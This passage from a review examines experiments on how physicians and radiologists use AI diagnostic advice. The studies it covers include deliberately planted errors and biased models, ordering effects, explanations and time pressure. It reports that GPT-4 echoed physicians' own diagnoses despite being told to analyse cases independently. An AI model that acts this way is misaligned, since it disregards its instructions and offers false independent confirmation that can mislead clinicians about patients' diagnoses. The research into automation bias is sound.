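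The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. In one check, the investigators corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for over- and underconfidence. The model with double counting still fitted best, but the weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own opinion. Much of the radiologists' apparent preference for their own judgement may come from how they used the slider.

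### Dividing cases between radiologist and machine

An ideal reader never does worse on average with AI advice, so a hospital can always show it to her without lowering her expected performance. For readers who make these mistakes, it can be better to withhold the advice or let the AI decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which arrangement would cost least at each level of AI probability, counting the cost of errors and about $10 of radiologist time per patient.

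For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. At very high costs, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output, and the AI should decide the cases in which it is confident. If radiologists used the AI's output without error, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI, so the recommendation to separate them depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes.

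The calculation also considers only one finding at a time. If the AI rules out an opacity with high confidence but gives a low-confidence result for a rib abnormality, a radiologist still has to open the image, and most of the time saving is lost. A hospital could save that time only on images where the AI gives a high-confidence result for every finding that matters.

### How findings differ within one tool

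Agarwal and colleagues also compared CheXpert with the radiologists on individual findings. The last column of the table shows how a statistically optimal combination of the AI and a radiologist's reading would rank.

| Finding | Radiologists the AI outperformed | Radiologists the best combination outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 89% | 89% |
| Airspace opacity | 69% | 71% |
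| Enlarged heart | 68% | 69% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 54% | 54% |
| Tubes, wires and other devices | 54% | 60% |
| Fracture | 49% | 51% |
| Pneumothorax | 43% | 43% |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung) | 42% | 47% |

Most radiologists would have done better by adopting the AI's ranking for atelectasis, but not for pneumothorax. These percentages are imprecise for the rarer findings because each radiologist saw few patients who had them, and they apply to only one model. The commercial product tested at hospitals in two countries was strongest on pneumothorax and fractures, so a radiologist who switches software may need to change which findings she defers to the AI on.

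It is less clear whether radiologists did defer more to the AI on atelectasis than on pneumothorax, because the investigators estimated weights for groups of findings rather than individual ones. The weight on the AI was 0.26 for ten findings pooled and 0.24 for whether the X-ray was abnormal overall. If radiologists gave the AI a similar weight on every finding, they would rely on it too little where it is strong and too much where it is weak, but a pooled weight can't show whether they did.

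The interface showed questions about narrower findings, such as consolidation, only if the radiologist gave the broader category a probability above 10%. AI advice that lowered her estimate for the category could therefore change several answers at once.

### Which radiologists gain

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used the same data to study which radiologists benefit from AI. They analysed 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings in the 324 patients. Some radiologists improved with AI and others got worse, but years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which. The AI's errors mattered more. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate over all findings together and on half of the individual findings. Some findings in the other half were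 rare, so the lack of a detectable effect there doesn't show that radiologists resisted bad advice.

Comparing radiologists' scores with and without AI can make the weaker ones appear to gain most purely by chance, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose two radiologists both get 90% of X-rays right in the long run, but in a short unaided session one scores 80% and the other 100%. If they then use an AI that has no effect, both will probably score about 90%, so the first will appear to gain 10 points and the second to lose 10.

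Yu and colleagues used split sampling. They measured a radiologist's skill on some of her unaided readings and calculated her gain from AI using others, so an unlucky reading could not both lower her measured skill and raise her measured gain. After this adjustment, weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more. Splitting the readings also makes the measure of skill less precise, which can make a real association harder to detect.

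Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, extended the analysis to all 227 radiologists. For each patient's case, he measured a radiologist's skill from her unaided readings of all her other patients, to avoid regression to the mean. Lower unaided accuracy alone had only a borderline association with larger gains (p = 0.052). The association became clearer once he accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more, perhaps because a reader who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer.

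The differences were small: a one-standard-deviation increase in calibration was associated with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation decrease in accuracy with an extra gain of about 0.7 points. Neither association was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists intended to match Yu's sample. Martin's accuracy measure is also insensitive to missed disease. For 13 of the 15 findings, only 4.3% of the experts' verdicts were positive, so a reader who always answered "absent" would be about 96% accurate on them.

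### Deliberately wrong advice on chest X-rays

Experiments with planted errors are more worrying. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians read the same eight X-rays as the 138 radiologists. The physicians did not share the radiologists' low opinion of advice labelled as AI, but both groups were less accurate when the advice was wrong. Every participant saw advice on every X-ray, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by the two wrong suggestions from the difficulty of those two cases.

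In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong.

| Session | Missed, when the AI wrongly gave a negative result | False alarms, when the AI wrongly gave a positive result |
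|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to be kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The increase in misses is large, but it is based on only four X-rays, and the unaided session always came first. Radiologists also raised more false alarms when they believed the AI's result would stay on file. This fits the worry about litigation that two of the aneurysm readers expressed.

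### From a pneumothorax mark to a CT request

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye about 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a CT-confirmed pneumothorax. The physicians first said whether they saw a pneumothorax, with "not sure, I would order a CT" as a third option. They then saw a commercial AI's output and said whether they would request a CT. The AI was right on all 20 images, so the experiment measures how physicians respond to correct advice and cannot detect commission or omission errors.

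Without AI, physicians correctly answered "present" in 93% of readings of large pneumothoraces and 55% of readings of subtle ones. After seeing the AI's mark, they requested a CT in 211 (62%) of the 339 readings in which they had said a subtle pneumothorax was absent.

That 62% resembles relative AI reliance, but a CT request is an ambiguous sign of reliance. A physician may order the scan to check a mark she doubts, or skip it because the mark has already convinced her.

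The headline result, a rise in CT requests from 8.1% to 26.7%, is much less reliable. Before the AI's output appeared, the investigators counted a CT request only if the physician answered "not sure". They counted physicians who answered "present" as not wanting a scan, even if they would have ordered one. For large pneumothoraces, physicians apparently switched to requesting a CT in 325 readings, but they had initially answered "absent" in only 58, so they had already recognised the pneumothorax in at least 267 of the apparent switches.

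The two answers were also logically inconsistent in 30% of readings. Excluding those readings, requests rose from 11.5% to 16.7%. The increase remained large for subtle pneumothoraces, at 18.6 percentage points, but nearly disappeared for patients without a pneumothorax.

Cırıl and colleagues conclude that the alert does not lead physicians to false positives, but the AI never raised a false alarm in their study. Missed cases also matter in practice, because physicians have no mark to follow when the AI misses a finding. The paper cites a comparison in which four commercial tools detected between 9% and 86% of small pneumothoraces.

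### How underweighting and over-reliance fit together

A radiologist can give an AI's prediction too little weight and still be misled by it. Suppose she estimates a 30% chance of an opacity on an X-ray that has none, and the AI gives 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would move to about 52%. Giving the AI full weight as independent evidence would take her to 91%. If she considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, she recommends follow-up above 33%, so even the smaller shift changes her decision. Researchers would classify this as automation bias in a planted-error experiment but as automation neglect in the Bayesian analysis.

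The two kinds of experiment also average over different cases. Bernstein's rates cover only X-rays with wrong advice, where any movement towards the AI does harm. The Bayesian weights come from all readings, including the many in which moving further towards the AI would have helped. The benchmarks differ too. Even an ideal reader can be misled by a convincing error, because she cannot know that the investigators planted it.

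The error rate probably explains less. Bernstein's invented AI was wrong on 13% of X-rays and separated positive from negative cases about as well as CheXpert did on its two main findings. Gaube's advice was wrong on 25%, which should have made attentive readers more cautious.

The format of the advice may matter more. Gaube's physicians saw a written diagnosis that they could adopt unchanged, and Bernstein's radiologists saw a positive or negative result. A radiologist who sees a probability of 40% has to decide how far to adjust their own estimate, and Agarwal's radiologists handled that middle range badly. But none of these experiments changed only the format, so testing this explanation would require showing the same radiologists the same AI errors, sometimes as probabilities and sometimes as diagnoses.

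## Written-case trials with language models and predictive models

In most chest X-ray experiments, the advice is a number or a few words, whereas advice from a language model includes a diagnosis and an argument for it. Investigators usually test this kind of advice with vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, examination and test results. With vignettes, every physician can judge the same patients, the investigators know the diagnosis, and they can plant errors in the advice without endangering anyone.

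### Scoring an open answer

Trials of language models tend to grade the reasoning as well as the answer, because several diagnoses may be reasonable on the facts given. A physician reading about a breathless patient could name dozens of diagnoses, whereas a radiologist deciding whether a film shows a pneumothorax has two possible answers.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, scored 50 physicians on written cases. The physicians had an hour to complete up to six cases from a set of 105 real ones. Researchers have used the set since the 1990s but never published it, so ChatGPT could not have learned the answers. According to Advisory Board (2024), physicians proposed three diagnoses for each case and listed the findings for and against each one. Graders also assessed their choice of next diagnostic steps.

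*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the language model and 74% for those with conventional resources alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model evidently benefited little from it, either because they rejected good advice or because they asked it less useful questions than the investigators did.

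Graders give partial credit for reasoning, so a score of 76% does not mean that 76% of the diagnoses were right. If the patient has a clot in the lung, a physician who ranks pneumonia first and the clot second, with sound reasons for both, can still earn much of the credit. She can also raise her score by copying the model's list of supporting findings, which a coloured mark on an image does not provide. Investigators cannot calculate RAIR or RSR from this kind of graded score.

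### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the clearest test of wrong advice in this format. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients.

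All the physicians could open or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case, and could also use conventional resources. For half the physicians, the investigators had introduced errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen.

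| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Simple difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The fall from 84.9% to 73.3% is 11.6 percentage points. Press accounts describe it as 14 points, a figure that comes from a statistical model's adjusted estimate of 14.0.

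Both figures understate the effect on the altered cases because they include three cases in which everyone had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the altered advice lowered scores by about 23 points per altered case, or 28 by the adjusted estimate. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their loss was about 33 points. But a physician who noticed one error may also have stopped believing the sound advice, and an average over six cases cannot separate this loss of trust from the effect of being misled.

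Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group without advice, so its gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. The investigators attribute the whole gap to automation bias, which overstates the bias. Without unaided readings, nobody knows how many physicians could have identified the errors, either.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, even when they could choose whether to look at it. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes such errors. If the model were wrong on one case in twenty instead of one in two, the same reactions would lower scores by about 1 point on average, although physicians might check a better model less.

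Massimo Ciccozzi, who co-wrote a letter about the trial in *NEJM AI*, told LaPresse that physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable than younger colleagues. The trial's abstract reports no result by experience. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) predicted the opposite in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the plan for a later trial of prompts to check LLM advice. They expected less experienced physicians to show more automation bias, which would be an odd prediction if the team had just found the reverse. The first trial also had 22 physicians in each group, so any comparison by experience would be very imprecise. Ciccozzi's claim is therefore weak evidence against the mammography experiment in which the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best.

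### Biased scores for three causes of respiratory failure

An earlier trial used the same kind of written case, but with a predictive model that gave scores. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician used symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays to judge nine patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians assessed each patient separately for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

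The first two cases came without AI and the next six with it. The model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be the cause. In three of the six cases the scores came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model that the investigators had deliberately biased against one of the three diagnoses, according to BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the registration. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray as an explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports these results:

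| Advice | Accuracy over the three diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard scores | 75.9% |
| Standard scores with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased scores | 61.7% |
| Biased scores with heatmap | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' scores by about 11 points, and adding the heatmap recovered only 2 of them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Unlike the Lahore trial, this one also tested clinicians without AI, so the 11 points estimate the harm from the biased model alone and don't include the lost benefit of correct advice. However, the unaided cases always came first and involved different patients.

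These figures pool pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, although Trials.co (2023), another copy of the registration, lists accuracy for each disease as a separate outcome. The bias was against one diagnosis, so pooling could hide a larger loss on that disease. If clinicians stayed at 73% on the other two diseases, their accuracy on the affected one fell by about 34 points, to 39%. A moderate loss on all three could also produce the same pooled figure.

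The 61.7% that clinicians scored with the biased model is much worse than it looks. If every patient had exactly one of the three diseases, a clinician who answered "no" to every question would score 67%. That figure is only illustrative, because some patients may have had more than one of the diseases.

### What later studies of explanations found

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model used as evidence but not how the model interpreted them. Written explanations can provide that interpretation, but later studies have produced conflicting results on whether they help.

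*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 advice for radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes them: one diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short reasons, and one diagnosis with a detailed step-by-step argument. The investigators left GPT-4's errors in the advice. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate, and the researchers conclude that the argument helped these radiologists find and correct the errors.

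In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, primary care physicians and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions with an AI prediction alone, a prediction with a language model's explanation, or example images of similar conditions. Digital Health Insights summarises the result as a warning that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good. One of the researchers says in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that even physicians deferred strongly when they read the explanation before forming their own view.

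These results may differ because the readers had different expertise. A radiologist can check each step of an argument about a scan, whereas a primary care physician who is unsure about a skin lesion may only be able to judge whether the argument sounds competent. Neither study tested this explanation. Sánchez similarly suggests that fluent language could convey more confidence than the advice deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly. Investigators could test it by giving physicians the same wrong diagnosis in confident and in hesitant wording.

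### Chest pain decisions before and after GPT-4's advice

The trials by Qazi's team and by Jabbour compare groups of answers, so they don't show which decisions the advice changed. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, asked for answers before and after the advice. Fifty US physicians saw an ECG and a video of an actor playing an overweight retired patient. The patient had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, and the patient's father had had a heart attack in his early sixties. Half the physicians saw a white man in the role and half saw a Black woman.

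The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions on triage, risk and treatment. They then read a GPT-4 response that the investigators had prepared for each of the first two questions, and could question the model themselves for the other two. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman, a gain of about 0.7 of a question in each group.

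Much of the gain came from the triage question. At first, only 12% of physicians gave the reference answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% preferred low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two to three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Physicians were willing to change their first answer, which counts against the idea that they keep it regardless of the software's advice.

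The investigators planted no errors, so a high rate of switching here could reflect good judgement or deference. They also had no group that reconsidered without advice. GPT-4 could not see the ECG and instead received a written summary stating that part of the tracing, the T wave, was flattened or inverted, a subtle change that some physicians had missed. Goh and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because the patient's formal risk score falls in the same category with or without the ECG finding. That answers the objection for the risk question, but learning of the finding from GPT-4's reply could still have changed a physician's mind about triage.

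When the investigators repeated the case on the version of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the answer that 62% of the physicians had first given. That reply would have confirmed those physicians' mistake instead of correcting it.

### A patient classification that outcomes contradicted

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested whether 223 physicians would learn from results that an AI tool was unreliable. Each physician treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

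| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

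In the first experiment, physicians treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the low label. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

How unreasonable this was depends on how much a physician could have learned from 60 patients. In the first experiment, a physician typically treated about 27 patients with the high label and 17 with the low one. With so few patients, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six. A physician who had good reason to believe the label could not have concluded with much confidence that it was wrong. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the system may have been sensible, since nobody had prior knowledge of the disease and the instructions did not describe the AI as experimental.

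The physicians' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment, where treated and untreated patients recovered equally often. By the end, a typical physician had seen about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, enough to rule out a large benefit. Yet the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered without comparing them with untreated patients. If so, they made a general mistake about evidence as much as they trusted AI.

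Physicians in the first experiment rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher did not follow the labels detectably more. The second experiment did not measure trust, so its evidence of continued trust is entirely behavioural. The same team had earlier found a similar pattern in internet volunteers without explicitly presenting the classification as AI, so any authoritative label might have the same effect. Investigators could isolate the part due to AI by copying the design of *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), in which 372 Danish primary care physicians received equally accurate information about urinary tract infections, described to some as an AI prediction and to others as a dipstick test result.

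### What a written case leaves out

The writer of a vignette has already done part of the diagnosis by choosing which details to include, such as the sentence about the T wave in the chest pain trial. In a clinic, a physician has to decide what to ask and which details matter, and early advice could change what she looks for. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed text or structured tasks. Its investigators instead had a voice-based assistant make suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient.

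Vignettes are especially useful for diseases too rare to study in routine care, but their design can exaggerate the software's benefit. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose the same 40 cases before and after seeing a model's advice, on the same day and without consulting any reference. Some of their improvement could have come from attempting each case twice, and they might have needed the model less if they could have looked up the diseases.

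Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based task cannot fully capture the risk in a real decision. They also limited their chest X-ray experiment to eight cases so that enough physicians would finish it. Most of these trials have the same constraint, which makes their results hard to interpret for individual diseases.

### Separating the case from the disease

When a trial has only one vignette per disease, readers can't tell whether physicians followed bad advice because of the disease or because of that particular patient. The low triage scores in the chest pain trial, for instance, may have much to do with the patient, whose symptoms had passed and whose ECG was only subtly abnormal. Averaging over diseases doesn't solve the problem, because the loss of about 23 points per altered case in the Lahore trial could mean a similar loss on all three cases, or 60 points on one and 5 on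 each of the others.

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a 2021 trial with 22 physicians in Japan and 16 vignettes covering 13 diagnoses. Heart failure, pancreatitis and pneumonia had two vignettes each, and the rest had one. The AI's list of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one in eight vignettes and omitted it in the other eight. Diseases with one vignette were therefore tested with either correct or incorrect advice, but not both, and the cases the AI got wrong may also have been harder for physicians.

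As with several clinicians reading the same films, adding physicians does little to make up for too few cases. When the same physicians read k vignettes for each of two diseases, the uncertainty in the difference between the diseases is roughly:

Standard error = √[2 × (C² ÷ k + R² ÷ (k × n))]

Here n is the number of physicians who read each vignette, C is how much the rate of following wrong advice varies between cases of the same disease, and R is the variation between physicians on a single case. Suppose C is 15 percentage points and R is 45. With one vignette per disease and 22 physicians, the standard error is about 25 points. Using 457 physicians would only reduce it to 21, whereas using ten vignettes per disease with 22 physicians would reduce it to 8.

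Investigators could also remove much of the effect of case difficulty by writing three versions of each vignette, with right advice, wrong advice and no advice, and randomly assigning physicians to them. The Lahore trial did this with right and wrong advice. The planted errors should be about equally plausible for each disease, since pneumonia is easier to mistake for heart failure than for gout. Investigators could estimate an error's plausibility from how often unaided physicians make the same wrong diagnosis.

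Ten vignettes for each of three diseases would make 30 cases, more than many physicians would finish. Each physician could instead read eight chosen at random, with the advice also randomized, and the investigators could combine the answers in a model that treats both cases and physicians as samples from larger groups.

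## Experiments on the order of advice, time pressure and prompts to check

A hospital can decide when clinicians see the software's advice, how long they have for each case, and what warnings appear on the screen, but it has little control over which patients arrive or which cases the software gets wrong. Researchers have tested all three factors by changing the workflow while keeping the cases the same. Most of the effects are small, and having clinicians answer before they see the advice can reduce how much they benefit when it is correct.

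### Reading an image before or after the AI

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested how the order of advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle next to those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight had to give provisional answers before they could open the AI's output, and could then revise them.

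Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately gave final answers that matched it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who gave their own answers before seeing it. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI marked a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

The triangle's own effect is easiest to see near the 60% cut-off. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings that scored just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Among those who answered before seeing the output, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. This smaller jump probably reflects real differences between the findings, because these radiologists hardly changed their answers after seeing the AI's. The triangle therefore accounts for roughly 13 of the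 28 points.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than radiologists who saw the advice first.

Answering first does not always make clinicians so reluctant to change their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions with and without a language model. They adopted the model's right answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of cases where the model was wrong. A written answer with sources may be more persuasive than a red triangle, but the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

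Overall accuracy was almost the same in Fogliato's two groups, at 91% with immediate advice and 90% with delayed advice. This is a weak test, since only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. A more informative comparison covers the findings on which the investigators expected radiologists to agree most, so that the reference diagnosis is more reliable:

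| Accuracy on these findings | Advice shown immediately | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. Answering first would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and it was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The break-even point is very uncertain because the 4-point gain has a standard error of about 4 points. The calculation also weights missed findings and false alarms equally.

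The order of advice seemed to matter less for findings that need immediate care. When the AI marked a critical finding, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the advice from the start and 65% if they answered first. For other findings, they did so 76% and 65% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. But they made this comparison only after seeing the results, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that chance could explain the difference between critical and other findings. The order also mattered more for findings on which radiologists often disagree, so the critical findings may have been clearer.

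In the Milan experiment with altered BI-RADS categories, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed the altered advice.

### A language model as first or second opinion

When the assistant is a language model, the order can change the advice itself, because the clinician's answer may be part of the model's input. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The assistant was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, then compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences.

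In one arm, physicians saw the diagnoses and next steps that GPT-4 proposed before writing their own. In the other, they first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answer into the system, and then kept or revised their answer. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

| | AI gives first opinion | AI gives second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
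| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Score before AI | Not measured | 75% |
| Score with AI | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The two AI arms did not differ significantly. The estimated difference was 3.0 points in favour of AI first (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). The investigators had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Neither arm did better than GPT-4 alone, which scored 87%.

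No separate group worked without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later received a second opinion. Their rise to 82% therefore includes anything they would have gained by reconsidering their answers without advice. Comparing the 75% with the 85% of the AI-first arm avoids that problem, but the two figures come from different physicians.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). These parts of the answer would affect a patient most, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The t-test used treats all 254 cases as independent, although each physician completed three or four on average. A correlation of only 0.1 between a physician's cases would raise the p-value to about 0.05.

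Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians who saw the AI's answer first anchored on it, giving too much weight to the first information they received, but the study did not measure this. It did measure whether GPT-4 anchored on physicians' answers, by comparing 29 of its analyses from each arm with the physicians' own first answers.

GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answer and in 48% when it had, even though it was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's input. Complete overlap on next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

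This makes agreement with the AI less reassuring. A physician who has missed a clot in the lung may give the AI her diagnoses, get back a list that contains all of them, and take it as independent confirmation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem in simulations where models received either expert or deliberately misleading reasoning from a clinician. A designer could avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

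In the language-model trial, the order could change both the advice and how physicians used it, which also limits comparison with the dog X-ray study. The veterinary radiologists saw the same AI output in both arms, so the differences in that study came from how they used it.

After a second opinion, the score on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, all but one by a single point. The trial does not report whether GPT-4 was wrong in those 12 cases, so they can't be counted as commission errors.

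### A ten-second limit on estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI program. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The program was highly accurate on about half the images. On the rest it made substantial errors, which were real rather than simulated and arose partly because it had been trained on only one of the three image collections used.

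The investigators counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, and with fewer it can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. For a sample with 30% tumour cells, even an estimate of 60% counted as correct.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
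|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those readings | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI brought estimates closer to the reference on average, although the AI round always came second and practice may have helped. The result was less favourable for the decision about sequencing. Experts crossed the 25% line to the AI's side in 67 of the 560 assisted readings, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. Those 38 negative consultations were 7% of assisted readings. Estimates could still improve on average because the average also counts movements towards the truth that don't cross the line.

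Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent. There were 19 in each condition, so few that the experiment could have missed a rise from 7% to about 10%. The errors were 8.4 points larger under the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they report no statistical test of this difference. If the readings are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger, so the increase may be due to chance.

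The last two rows of the table come from the anchoring model, a regression that predicts the final estimate:

Final estimate = constant + (b × first estimate) + (a × AI estimate) + an adjustment for each expert

If two readings have the same first estimate but the AI's estimate is 10 points higher in one, the model predicts that the final estimate in that reading will be 4.1 points higher without a time limit and 4.8 points higher with one. A separate measure, the version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the time limit, a statistically significant increase.

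Some of the weight on the AI would probably appear even if the experts ignored its advice. Suppose an expert first estimates 30% for a sample that really has 50% tumour cells. The expert's second estimate is likely to be closer to 50%, and a reasonably accurate AI will also give a figure near 50%. In the model, the correction then counts as weight on the AI, even though the expert made it alone. A time limit could increase this effect by making first estimates less accurate.

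Experts gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad, but the same problem applies, because a second look without AI would also tend to move their estimates towards the more accurate figure.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, whatever its accuracy. Experts who felt more confident in an assisted estimate had relied on the AI more. The advice may have given them confidence, or they may have felt confident because the AI agreed with what they already saw.

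A countdown is also an unusual kind of time pressure. Pathologists normally hurry because many specimens are waiting, and they can spend longer on a difficult one by working faster on others. Simulator operators who had to check an aid while doing other tasks faced pressure more like this.

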